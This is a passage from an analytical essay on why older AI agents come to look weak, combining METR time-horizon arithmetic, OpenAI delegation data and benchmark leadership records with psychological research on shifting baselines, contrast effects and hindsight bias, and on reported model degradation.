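Naam also claims that real-world horizons are growing more slowly, so that the gap widens every month. Google has published data for only one period, so this claim depends on OpenAI's data. Naam compares OpenAI's 80% horizons in June and October. On METR's trend, the horizon would double only about once in those four months, and a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide that.

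A rough calculation shows that little can be concluded from OpenAI's published success rates. It assumes that the two groups of tasks last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for March and again for October. The first two rows below use each month's own slope, and the last two use the average of the two slopes.

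| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, same slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80%, same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The same four success rates can give growth as fast as METR's latest estimate or almost none, depending on how the curves are fitted. With separate slopes, the October curve is flatter, so the 80% horizon barely changes even though success doubled on one group of tasks and nearly tripled on the other. The October result of 16 minutes happens to match Naam's figure, but he made an adjustment that this calculation leaves out.

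The slow growth in the second row is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months. An agent that did worse on long tasks would have appeared to improve faster, because the curve would have been steeper. METR's tests favour a shared slope, which gives the fastest growth, though METR ran them on its own benchmark tasks, not OpenAI's. The published rates for longer tasks can't show whether the curve really flattened, but the short tasks in Naam's more detailed data could.

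The trend is even harder to read when researchers change which tasks they delegate. Suppose that in March half of the tasks they delegate are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 20%. The average is 55%. By October, success has risen to 95% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, and researchers trust the agents enough that 70% of the tasks they delegate are hard. The average is now 56.5%. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agents had hardly improved, although their success rate on hard tasks had doubled.

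The success rate can also rise while the models stay the same, if researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and stop delegating them. OpenAI's figures could therefore overstate growth as well as understate it. To separate improvement in the models from changes in what researchers delegate, the company would have to run its March and October models on the same sample of tasks.

More useful evidence comes from METR's newer results, in which Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons on costlier tasks were closer to OpenAI's internal figures, while doubling times were similar. This supports Naam on the level of the horizons but counts against him on their growth, at least over the range that METR tested. The Remote Labor Index also counts against him on growth, since agents' success on paid projects rose as fast as benchmark progress would suggest.

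Neither result covers work that depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge or months of follow-up. Progress could well be slower on such work, but METR's grades for judgement tasks are too coarse to show whether it is. Epoch's staff tasks could eventually help, because Epoch can give them to each new generation of agents and grade them by the same standard. But it has already removed one simple task, making a chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, the average score will understate how much of Epoch's work agents have taken over.

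## How much of an old system's apparent weakness is arithmetic?

Last year's best agent would look poor beside this year's even if every test were fair and nobody misjudged the results, because at the latest measured rate of growth, its time horizon is only about a tenth as long. METR's logistic curve converts that ratio into a success rate.

### What a year does to a model

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, the 50% horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year (12/3.6), which makes it about 10 times longer (2^3.3). If the best agent now has a 50% horizon of ten hours, the best agent of a year ago had a horizon of about one hour.

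The new agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks. For the old agent, a ten-hour task is 3.3 doublings beyond its horizon. With a slope of 0.6, its chance of success is σ(−0.6 × 3.3), or about 12%.

| Age of the older leader | Its horizon, as a share of the new leader's | Its success rate on tasks the new leader completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 73% | 43% |
| 6 months | 32% | 27% |
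| 1 year | 10% | 12% |
| 2 years | 1% | 2% |

The calculation uses only the ratio between the two horizons, so it doesn't matter whether the new horizon is ten hours or four. Real models fit the calculation fairly well. METR estimates a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. But Opus 4.6's confidence interval alone allows a ratio anywhere from five to 66.

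The 12% also depends on the growth rate. The year-old agent would succeed 19% of the time at the slow end of METR's interval, a doubling time of 4.9 months, and 3% of the time at the fast end. Naam argues that horizons on real research work grow much more slowly. With a doubling time of 19 months, the slowest estimate based on OpenAI's success rates, the year-old agent would succeed 41% of the time. Old agents should therefore look weak mainly at the kinds of work where agents improve fast.

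The old agent's ability has not changed. A year ago, the longest tasks it could complete half the time were one-hour tasks, and no other agent matched that. If the trend also held in the year before, the previous leader would have completed about 12% of one-hour tasks.

### The gap on short tasks

The same two agents look much more alike on short tasks:

| Task length | Year-old agent (1-hour horizon) | New agent (10-hour horizon) | Gap in points |
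|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99.6% | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 90% | 98% | 9 |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 96% | 19 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 88% | 38 |
| About 3 hours | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 10 hours | 12% | 50% | 38 |
| 40 hours | 4% | 23% | 19 |

Someone who uses agents only for one-minute jobs would hardly notice the upgrade. The gap in success rates is widest on tasks of about three hours, which is halfway between the two horizons on a logarithmic scale. It narrows on very long tasks because both agents usually fail at them.

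Small gaps can still matter to someone who runs a lot of tasks. Out of a thousand one-minute tasks, the old agent would fail about 28 and the new one about 4.

Something similar happened in 2025. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's first task set, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* points out.

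Logistic curves fitted to those figures give GPT-5 an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and Opus 4.5 an 85% chance. For a task of nearly five hours, the chances are 35% for GPT-5 and 50% for Opus 4.5. METR was still using the fitting program that made curves slightly too shallow, which may have hidden a small lead for Opus 4.5 on short tasks. Even so, someone who gave both models short tasks could reasonably have seen no progress, even though the horizon on METR's chart had doubled.

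### People move on to harder tasks

People rarely keep giving a better agent the same work. Suppose that last year a user gave an agent equal numbers of 5-minute, 15-minute and one-hour tasks, and it completed 72% of them. This year the user gives a new agent tasks ten times as long, and it also completes 72%, so the user sees no change in the success rate.

If the user then tries the old agent on this year's tasks, it completes 32%. That result is correct, but the user has no reason to repeat last year's tasks, of which the old agent would still complete 72% and the new one 94%. The user also gives the new agent any easy jobs that still come up, and so never sees the old one do well.

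OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks to coding agents as the year went on. In January they used the agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they also relied on them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding office hours.

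However, every category of work grew over those months, including the code-writing that had dominated in January. OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence that people add harder tasks, but not that they stop delegating the easy ones.

### From useless to useful

A user also has to decide whether an agent is worth using at all. Suppose that a successful attempt saves 60 minutes of work, a failed one saves nothing, and the user spends 20 minutes checking the result either way. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average gain in minutes is:

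gain per attempt = 60p − 20

An agent has to succeed one time in three for the user to break even on time. If it succeeds 23% of the time, the user loses about six minutes per attempt on average, and if it succeeds 50% of the time, the user gains ten.

Applied to a task that takes a person four hours, with a slope of 0.6, the formula gives:

| Agent's 50% horizon | Success rate | Average gain per attempt |
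|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 14% | −11 minutes |
| 1 hour | 23% | −6 minutes |
| 2 hours | 35% | +1 minute |
| 4 hours | 50% | +10 minutes |
| 8 hours | 65% | +19 minutes |

Each row comes one doubling, or 3.6 months on METR's latest trend, after the last. The agent doesn't change dramatically between any two rows, but a user who tries the one-hour agent has good reason to give up on it. If that user comes back seven months later, the agent is worth using on every task of this kind, and the change feels like a breakthrough.

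The success rates OpenAI measured on its researchers' tasks rose through this range in 2026. With the times assumed here, the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks would change the result from losing six minutes to saving nearly eight. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rise from 13% to 35% would change it from losing 12 minutes to saving one.

The break-even point is the checking time divided by the time saved, so it varies a lot between jobs. If checking took five minutes, an agent would need to succeed only one time in 12, and every agent in the table would be worth using. If it took 50 minutes, none of them would be. In 2025, one user may have been right to call an agent useless and another right to praise the same agent, because one job was slower to check than the other.

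Mistakes that the user misses when checking raise the break-even success rate further. If the user misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later wastes two hours, the rate rises from 33% to 44%.

The threshold is also less sharp when people help the agent. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention. An agent that isn't worth using unaided may be worth using if someone corrects it partway through, although the corrections take up some of the time saved. Because people in a large organisation have different tasks and thresholds, total use should also rise more smoothly than any one person's.

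Agent use still rose very fast at OpenAI. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August. TechRadar reported that the figure was $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. On METR's trend, the time horizon would grow by only about 50% in two months. Crossing a threshold could explain such a steep rise in use, but so could larger budgets and running several agents at once. OpenAI's two reports may also have counted use somewhat differently.

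### When every old model scores near zero

A test hard enough to challenge current agents can erase the differences between older ones. Take three old agents with horizons of five minutes, 15 minutes and one hour, and a current agent with a horizon of ten hours:

| Agent's 50% horizon | Score on 15-minute tasks | Score on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 28% | 0.5% |
| 15 minutes | 50% | 1.2% |
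| 1 hour | 77% | 3.9% |
| 10 hours | 96% | 23% |

The step from five minutes to one hour is a 12-fold improvement, and the step from one hour to ten hours is a tenfold one. On the 40-hour tasks, the first step adds three points and the second adds 19. A reader who saw only the new test would think agents had made almost no progress until the latest one. On the 15-minute tasks, the first step adds more than the second, so the latest improvement looks less important.

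Low scores are also hard to tell apart. To separate the two weakest agents reliably (by twice the standard error), a researcher would need about 37 tasks per agent if the tasks took 15 minutes, but about 1,200 if they took 40 hours. Few benchmarks have 1,200 tasks of any length. With only 100 of the 40-hour tasks, the weakest agent could easily beat the second-weakest by luck.

The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both ended up at zero on the NanoGPT speedrun after METR reran their results. Either model might have been close to a real improvement, but we can't tell from the scores which was closer.

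The problem gets worse as the comparison covers more years. According to Epoch AI, most tests on which GPT-3 scored above chance were close to saturated before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, and its smaller o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

Epoch therefore used different benchmarks to compare each pair of successive GPT generations. It looked for widely cited tests from each period, especially ones on which the earlier model struggled. This is a sensible way to show what progress looked like at the time, but it guarantees that the earlier model starts with a low score.

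### Many small releases

Time horizons let us compare models without changing tests. Epoch calculates that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The first increase took nearly three years and the second took 29 months, so in both cases the horizon doubled a little more often than every seven months.

Those ratios come from METR's first task set. On the January 2026 set, GPT-5's horizon is about 61 times GPT-4's. GPT-4's horizon is 35% shorter on the new set, and METR never retested GPT-3, so the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shrinks from 36-fold to about 23-fold. GPT-5 was a very large step from GPT-4 on both sets, but which of the two steps was larger depends on the tasks.

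Few people went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though. Other models came out in between, and the leader just before GPT-5's launch in August 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, with a horizon of one hour and 50 minutes. Before that, o3 had led with one hour and 32 minutes, according to tdo. GPT-5's horizon was only 25% longer than Grok 4's, which may be one reason its launch disappointed many people.

With a slope of 0.6, Grok 4 would complete about 45% of the tasks that GPT-5 completes half the time, and GPT-4 would complete about 6%. Someone who switched from Grok 4 to GPT-5 and tried ten such tasks would probably not notice a difference. Yet 14 or 15 successive improvements of 25% add up to a 25-fold improvement.

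Small steps have become normal. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, and Mantell and Stewart report that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by the summer of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

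A trend of 14 ECI points a year adds only about two points in seven weeks. On Epoch AI's list of leading reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 by 2.0 points in March 2025, and o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.4 points two weeks later. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, beating GPT-5.5 Pro by one point.

The best ECI score rose by 36 points from GPT-4 to Fable 5. As a rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the rise amounts to about seven doublings, or a more than hundredfold increase. No single release after GPT-4 came close to an increase of that size.

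GPT-4 stayed in first place for so long partly because it was far ahead in 2023 and few companies could compete with it. Some of the 17 changes in first place also probably came from measurement error. In late 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, Gemini 3 Flash at 152.9 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, but Gemini 3 Pro's interval of 151.5 to 158.4 included both of the other scores. Errors of a few points can easily put the wrong model in first place for seven weeks, but they can't explain a rise of 36 points.

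## Why do people discount an advance once it is surpassed?

Fast growth explains why a year-old agent fails at today's tasks, but not why someone who admired that agent at the time might now think it was never much good. Psychologists have studied several habits of judgement that could cause this change of mind, mostly in experiments unrelated to AI.

### From fish stocks to software

In a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measure later losses from there. The stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, and the smaller stocks become the new normal. A huge decline over a century can therefore look modest to everyone who studies it. One of Pauly's examples was a colleague's grandfather, who in the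 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin had largely disappeared from those waters by the time Pauly wrote.

Pauly later extended the idea to society at large. He wrote in The Solutions Journal that every generation judges change against the world it first knew and commonly ignores the baselines of earlier generations.

In AI, too, the standard moves along with what it is supposed to measure, so the change looks smaller than it is. The moving baseline hid a loss when fish stocks fell, but because agents improve, here it hides a gain and makes older agents look worse than they did when they were new.

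The change also happens within one person's memory. Pauly's young scientists had never seen the earlier fish stocks, but someone who now dismisses GPT-4 may have used it every day in 2023, so ignorance can't explain their change of mind. Ignorance is a better explanation for newcomers who first tried an agent in 2026 and have no earlier one to remember.

### The same thing beside a better one

In a 1947 experiment, the psychologist Harry Helson had people lift two weights in succession and describe the second. According to *Methods of adaptation level* (2014), they chose from nine answers between "very, very light" and "very, very heavy", without being told what counted as medium. Helson also warned them to judge each weight as it was, not as they thought it should be.

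Helson proposed that people compare each weight with an "adaptation level", a kind of running average of what they have experienced. In a simplified version, someone who has lifted 100, 200 and 400 grams has an adaptation level of 200 grams, the geometric mean, so 200 grams feels medium. If they then lift 800 and 1,600 grams, the level rises to 400 grams and the same 200 grams feels light.

In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958) had people judge a series of weights with and without an extra "anchor" weight for comparison. An anchor as heavy as the heaviest weight in the series made the series seem heavier, while much heavier anchors, up to 347 grams, made it seem lighter. If people judge AI models the same way, a slightly better successor could make the model it replaces look better, and only a much better one would make it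 look worse.

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, replaced Helson's average with two comparisons:

judgement = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

The range value is an item's position between the worst and best items a person has in mind. The frequency value is the share of the other items it beats, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Researchers usually test the theory by asking people to rate every item in a lopsided set, as *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* explains. An item gets a lower rating when most of the set lies near the top, even if the best and worst items stay the same.

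Suppose a user is thinking about an agent that completes 40% of their jobs, and w is one half:

| Success rates of the agents the user has in mind | Range value | Frequency value | Judgement of the 40% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 10, 40, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The agent completes 40% of the jobs in every row. Four better agents came out between the first and second rows. The only change between the second and third is that the user forgot two weak agents.

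### Old voices and new competitors

The best evidence that people discount AI output once it is surpassed comes from synthetic speech. Listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5, and researchers report the average as a "mean opinion score". *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) had listeners rate leading speech systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. Follow-up experiments, summarised in ADAPT Centre's *New Research Reassesses the Evaluation of Speech Synthesis Technology* (2023), found that both better and worse competitors affect a system's score.

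Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested how ratings change when the worst systems are removed. They started from an earlier test of 187 systems and ran new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. In the original test, no listener gave the lowest rating to any recording from the top 11. When new listeners heard only those 11, they gave many recordings the lowest rating, even though five of the 11 "systems" were real human speech. One system's score fell by 1.28 points.

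Some of that fall could be luck, because a system chosen for its high score may have been overrated. But each system had 304 ratings in the original test, so luck should account for only a tenth or two of a point. Stricter listeners can't explain the whole fall either, since some of the best systems scored slightly higher than before.

Google's Tacotron 2 may show the same effect over time. Its reported score fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these scores aren't directly comparable because the tests used different listeners, sentences and set-ups. They suspect that researchers unintentionally narrowed the range of quality in their tests by comparing Tacotron 2 with ever better systems.

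*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such effect when professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, with up to four on the screen at once. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by only about half a point on average. That is trivial compared with the differences among the ten translation sources, whose average scores ranged from 64.5 to 83.2 with three translations per screen.

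The translators' scale may explain the difference. It described what each range of scores meant in practice. A score of 45 to 60, for example, meant that a translation was usable only after substantial revision, and a better translation next to it doesn't change how much revision it needs. But the translators also saw every translation of a document over several screens, so they already knew what a good one looked like. The experiment therefore measured the effect of placing one more strong translation alongside, rather than the effect of seeing one for the first time.

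No published study appears to have asked the same people to rate an agent's work before and after seeing a better agent's. The speech tests come close, but their old and new scores came from different listeners. The claim that these effects explain how people remember AI agents is therefore an inference. A fairly cheap test would be to have people rate recorded runs by a 2024 agent, show half of them runs by a 2026 agent, and then have everyone rate the first set again.

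### "I saw that coming"

Hindsight could also make an old advance seem less surprising than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect of hindsight in 1975, in experiments reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Before estimating, some also read a sentence that presented one outcome as the real one.

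Fischhoff asked students to estimate how likely the British had been to win a historical conflict. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. He made 24 comparisons of this kind, some with false outcomes, and in all of them students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't been told.

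Another study, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, is closer to the AI case because it tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, participants estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall those estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events that hadn't.

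Fischhoff's 1975 experiments have a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), which repeated the second experiment with 890 people, and two failures, including a preregistered attempt by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The exact size of the effect Fischhoff found is therefore not very reliable.

In Fischhoff's data, telling people that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If memories of AI forecasts shifted by the same factor, someone who had given an agent a 10% chance of some achievement would later remember saying about 18%. Hindsight bias could therefore explain why people say they saw an advance coming. It is a weaker explanation for why they say it was never impressive, since a person can expect a bridge to open on time and still admire it.

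### When real failures become rare

People may also change what they count as a failure. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and judged whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue part of the range. For some participants, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who kept seeing the same mixture didn't change their answers.

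That experiment had only 21 participants, but several larger experiments found the same effect. It persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer. In an experiment with 91 students, asking them to answer consistently didn't reduce the effect. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students reduced it by about 30%, judging by the fitted model, but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue.

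The effect extended beyond colours. As threatening faces became rarer, people saw more neutral faces as threatening. In a set of 240 research proposals, people rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones once clearly unethical proposals had become rare.

Suppose an old agent does 100 jobs and produces 40 broken results, 30 that are usable but flawed, and 30 good ones. Its successor produces 5 broken, 35 flawed and 60 good. A user who counts only broken results as failures would see the failure rate fall from 40% to 5%. But if the user starts to count flawed results too, because broken ones are now so rare, the new agent also fails 40% of the time, and the user sees no progress. Looking back with this wider definition, the user would put the old agent's failure rate at 70%.

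Other research has found the opposite effect, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain. When people search for something rare in an image, they tend to miss it more often and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Checking an agent's work involves both kinds of task. A user might complain about a clumsy sentence in plain view and miss a rare error buried in 2,000 lines of code.

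It is also unclear whether this mechanism is separate from contrast. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that Parducci's theory can predict the size and timing of the colour shift. If so, rare failures and better competitors may lower people's opinion of an old agent for the same reason.

### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. She also noted that useful programs soon became an ordinary part of whatever field adopted them. AI researchers were left with the unsolved problems, so the field always seemed to consist of things that didn't work yet.

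The best-known statement of this tendency is in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter's wording could describe how people use the label "AI", much as they stop calling a successful product a prototype, but Tesler's is about intelligence itself and means that no machine could ever qualify.

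*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments, published in 2023, in which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea. They listed 20 human attributes: ten that AI shares, such as using logic, language and memory, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, morals or relationships. The 200 people they surveyed broadly agreed with this division. About 800 others then read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential to being human.

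Santoro and Monin call this result the "AI effect", but it is narrower than what McCorduck and Tesler described. Santoro and Monin had predicted that people would also downgrade the shared attributes, but they didn't. Participants who read about AI considered logic as essential to being human as the others did. That counts against the simplest version of the AI effect, in which a skill loses its status as soon as a machine has it. The experiments also measured what people think makes someone human, not what they consider a sign of intelligence or a technical achievement.

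Santoro and Monin also collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In their summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, they point this out and ask whether people who use these systems every day still react the same way.

*Moving the Goal Posts* found that after ChatGPT's release, people on art forums and in professional reviews came to put more weight on criteria that don't apply to AI. In an experiment, people who had first rated an AI-made sculpture did the same when they then rated a human-made one. But the forums and reviews could have changed for other reasons, and the study was about how people judge human art. None of this research asked people to reconsider an older AI system after a newer one had surpassed it.

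### When raising the standard is learning

Changing the standard can be the right response to evidence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. Its win showed that a program could play chess at that level without general intelligence, so people had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of it.

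Success at a task can be a good sign of wider ability in people and a poor one in machines. A child who multiplies eight-digit numbers mentally is probably good at other mathematics too, but a calculator isn't. Similarly, an employer could reasonably expect a person who solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified to be a competent developer. But when agents reached high scores on it, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. The benchmark was therefore a weaker sign of professional skill than it had seemed, so it was sensible to ask for a harder test.

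Monin objects to one common version of this defence. He told Simmons that people dismiss each advance as only "mimicry and pattern matching", although humans also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. His objection works against anyone who rejects a machine's success because of a method that people also use, but not against someone who can name a related task that the machine still fails, because others can check that claim.

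Learning that a test was poor also doesn't erase the advance. Even if solving the tasks turns out not to take a competent developer, it is still true that no earlier system could solve them. Someone who forgets this when revising their view of the test discounts real progress. One safeguard is to write down in advance which result would count as impressive. People can still change their minds later, but they have to explain what they learned about the test from the result.

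### Sometimes the model did get worse

People also complain that a model has gotten worse since they first tried it. Their standards may have risen, but the model may also have actually gotten worse, because companies can change a model, or the software that runs it, without changing its name.

In July 2023, after months of complaints about GPT-4, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the model. Asked whether various numbers were prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's coding answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many users felt the results proved them right.

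The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither could really tell which numbers were prime. If all 500 numbers had been non-prime, the June version would have appeared far better than the March version. The coding result had a similar flaw, because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test counted such answers as failures even when the code was correct.

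GPT-4's behaviour had therefore changed a lot, but these tests didn't show that it had become less capable. The change could still cause trouble for anyone whose software or prompts relied on the old behaviour. Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, denied that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber" and suggested that heavy users start to notice problems they had missed before. That is plausible, but he offered it as a hypothesis, which the dispute didn't test.

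In 2025, users of Anthropic's models had better grounds for complaint. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic explained that three overlapping faults had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change on August 29 the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third disrupted how the system selected the next word.

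Anthropic's own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users also had very different experiences. If the misrouting had been random, someone who sent 50 requests a day at the original 0.8% rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of having at least one go to the wrong server on a given day. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Both groups could describe their experience accurately and still disagree about whether Claude had got worse.

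Rerunning saved tasks helps show whether a model has changed or the user's standards have. If the old prompts still produce equally good results, the user's standards have probably risen. But small declines are hard to detect. A tester would need about 1,100 runs before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that a success rate had dropped from 80% to 75%. Rare faults are even harder to detect this way. A routing fault that affected 0.8% of requests would have lowered an 80% success rate only to 79.4%, even if every misrouted request had failed. Complaints that begin around the same date and share an odd symptom, such as Thai characters in an English answer, are better evidence of such a fault than a general feeling that the model has declined.

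## Do recorded forecasts and first reactions bear out the shifting baseline?

Anyone who says in late 2026 that GPT-4 never impressed them is relying on memory, which the shifting-baseline effect would distort. A review or forecast written in 2023 avoids this problem because its author didn't know what would come next. Dated statements are therefore the best available check on whether people think less of an AI system once better ones exist.

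If the shifting baseline effect is real, people should praise a model at release and belittle it a year or two later. If people were unimpressed from the start, that would count against the effect, because their low opinion later could be explained without a change of standard. The two judgements must also be about the same question. Someone who says GPT-4 was a huge advance in 2023 and a poor choice in 2026 hasn't changed their mind, because both can be true.

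### Praise at release, and afterwards

GPT-4 had a very warm reception when it was released in March 2023. The journalist Garrison Lovely recalls in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025) that companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built it into their products. Soon after the release, leading researchers began to warn publicly that advanced AI could threaten human existence. Lovely thinks those warnings came largely from a sense that AI was further along than people had realised.

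Two and a half years later, Lovely wrote that GPT-4 would be "dead on arrival" if it came out now. At least 136 newer models beat it on a combined set of benchmarks, and it cost about 11 times as much per token as GPT-5. The article doesn't show the predicted change from praise to contempt, though, because it also describes GPT-4 as the model that shocked the world. Lovely compares the product with today's products and the advance with what existed in 2023, and the judgement of the advance hasn't changed.

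Disappointment came much sooner with OpenAI's o3. The forecaster Peter Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that o3 was shocking when OpenAI demonstrated it in December 2024, because its benchmark results were far better than anyone had anticipated. When the model came out in April 2025, it was underwhelming compared with the expectations the demonstration had raised. The results had come to seem normal within four months, before most people could use the model. Wildeford still counted o3 among the few models since GPT-4 that had shocked the world, so the disappointment was with the release rather than the advance.

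Claude's recent models are too new for a proper test. When Claude Opus 4.5 set METR's time-horizon record of nearly five hours in December 2025, METR said it would be surprised if the true figure were 20 hours or more, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Opus 4.6 more than doubled the record within three months, but that doesn't show whether anyone's opinion of Opus 4.5 changed. Opus 4.6 is only ten months old.

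### "Is AI hitting a wall?"

GPT-5 got a cool reception. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *New Yorker* asked whether AI would get much better. A low opinion of GPT-5 today is therefore poor evidence for a shifting baseline, since many people already held it the week the model came out.

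Lovely replied that the critics' comparison was uneven, because they set GPT-5 against rival models only a few months old but set GPT-4 against GPT-3, which was 34 months older. When asked which benchmarks supported the *New Scientist* article, its author named MMLU, which was nearly saturated, and HumanEval. GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%, so no successor to GPT-4 could have gained more than 33 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where scores still had room to rise, GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 65%.

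Lovely accepts that GPT-5 might be a slowdown from the very fast pace before it. He points out that most early ChatGPT users came to GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, not GPT-3. METR put GPT-3.5's time horizon at 36 seconds and GPT-4's at about five minutes, so those users saw an eightfold increase within about four months. GPT-5's horizon was only 25% longer than the previous leader Grok 4's.

GPT-5's critics still remembered GPT-4 as a leap so large that its successor couldn't match it. But they had come to take for granted the progress in between, including o3, so they gave GPT-5 credit only for its lead over the models of that summer. Lovely suggests that OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5", and that o3 would probably have seemed worthier of the name. The baseline did shift, but this made the new model look worse without hurting the old one's reputation.

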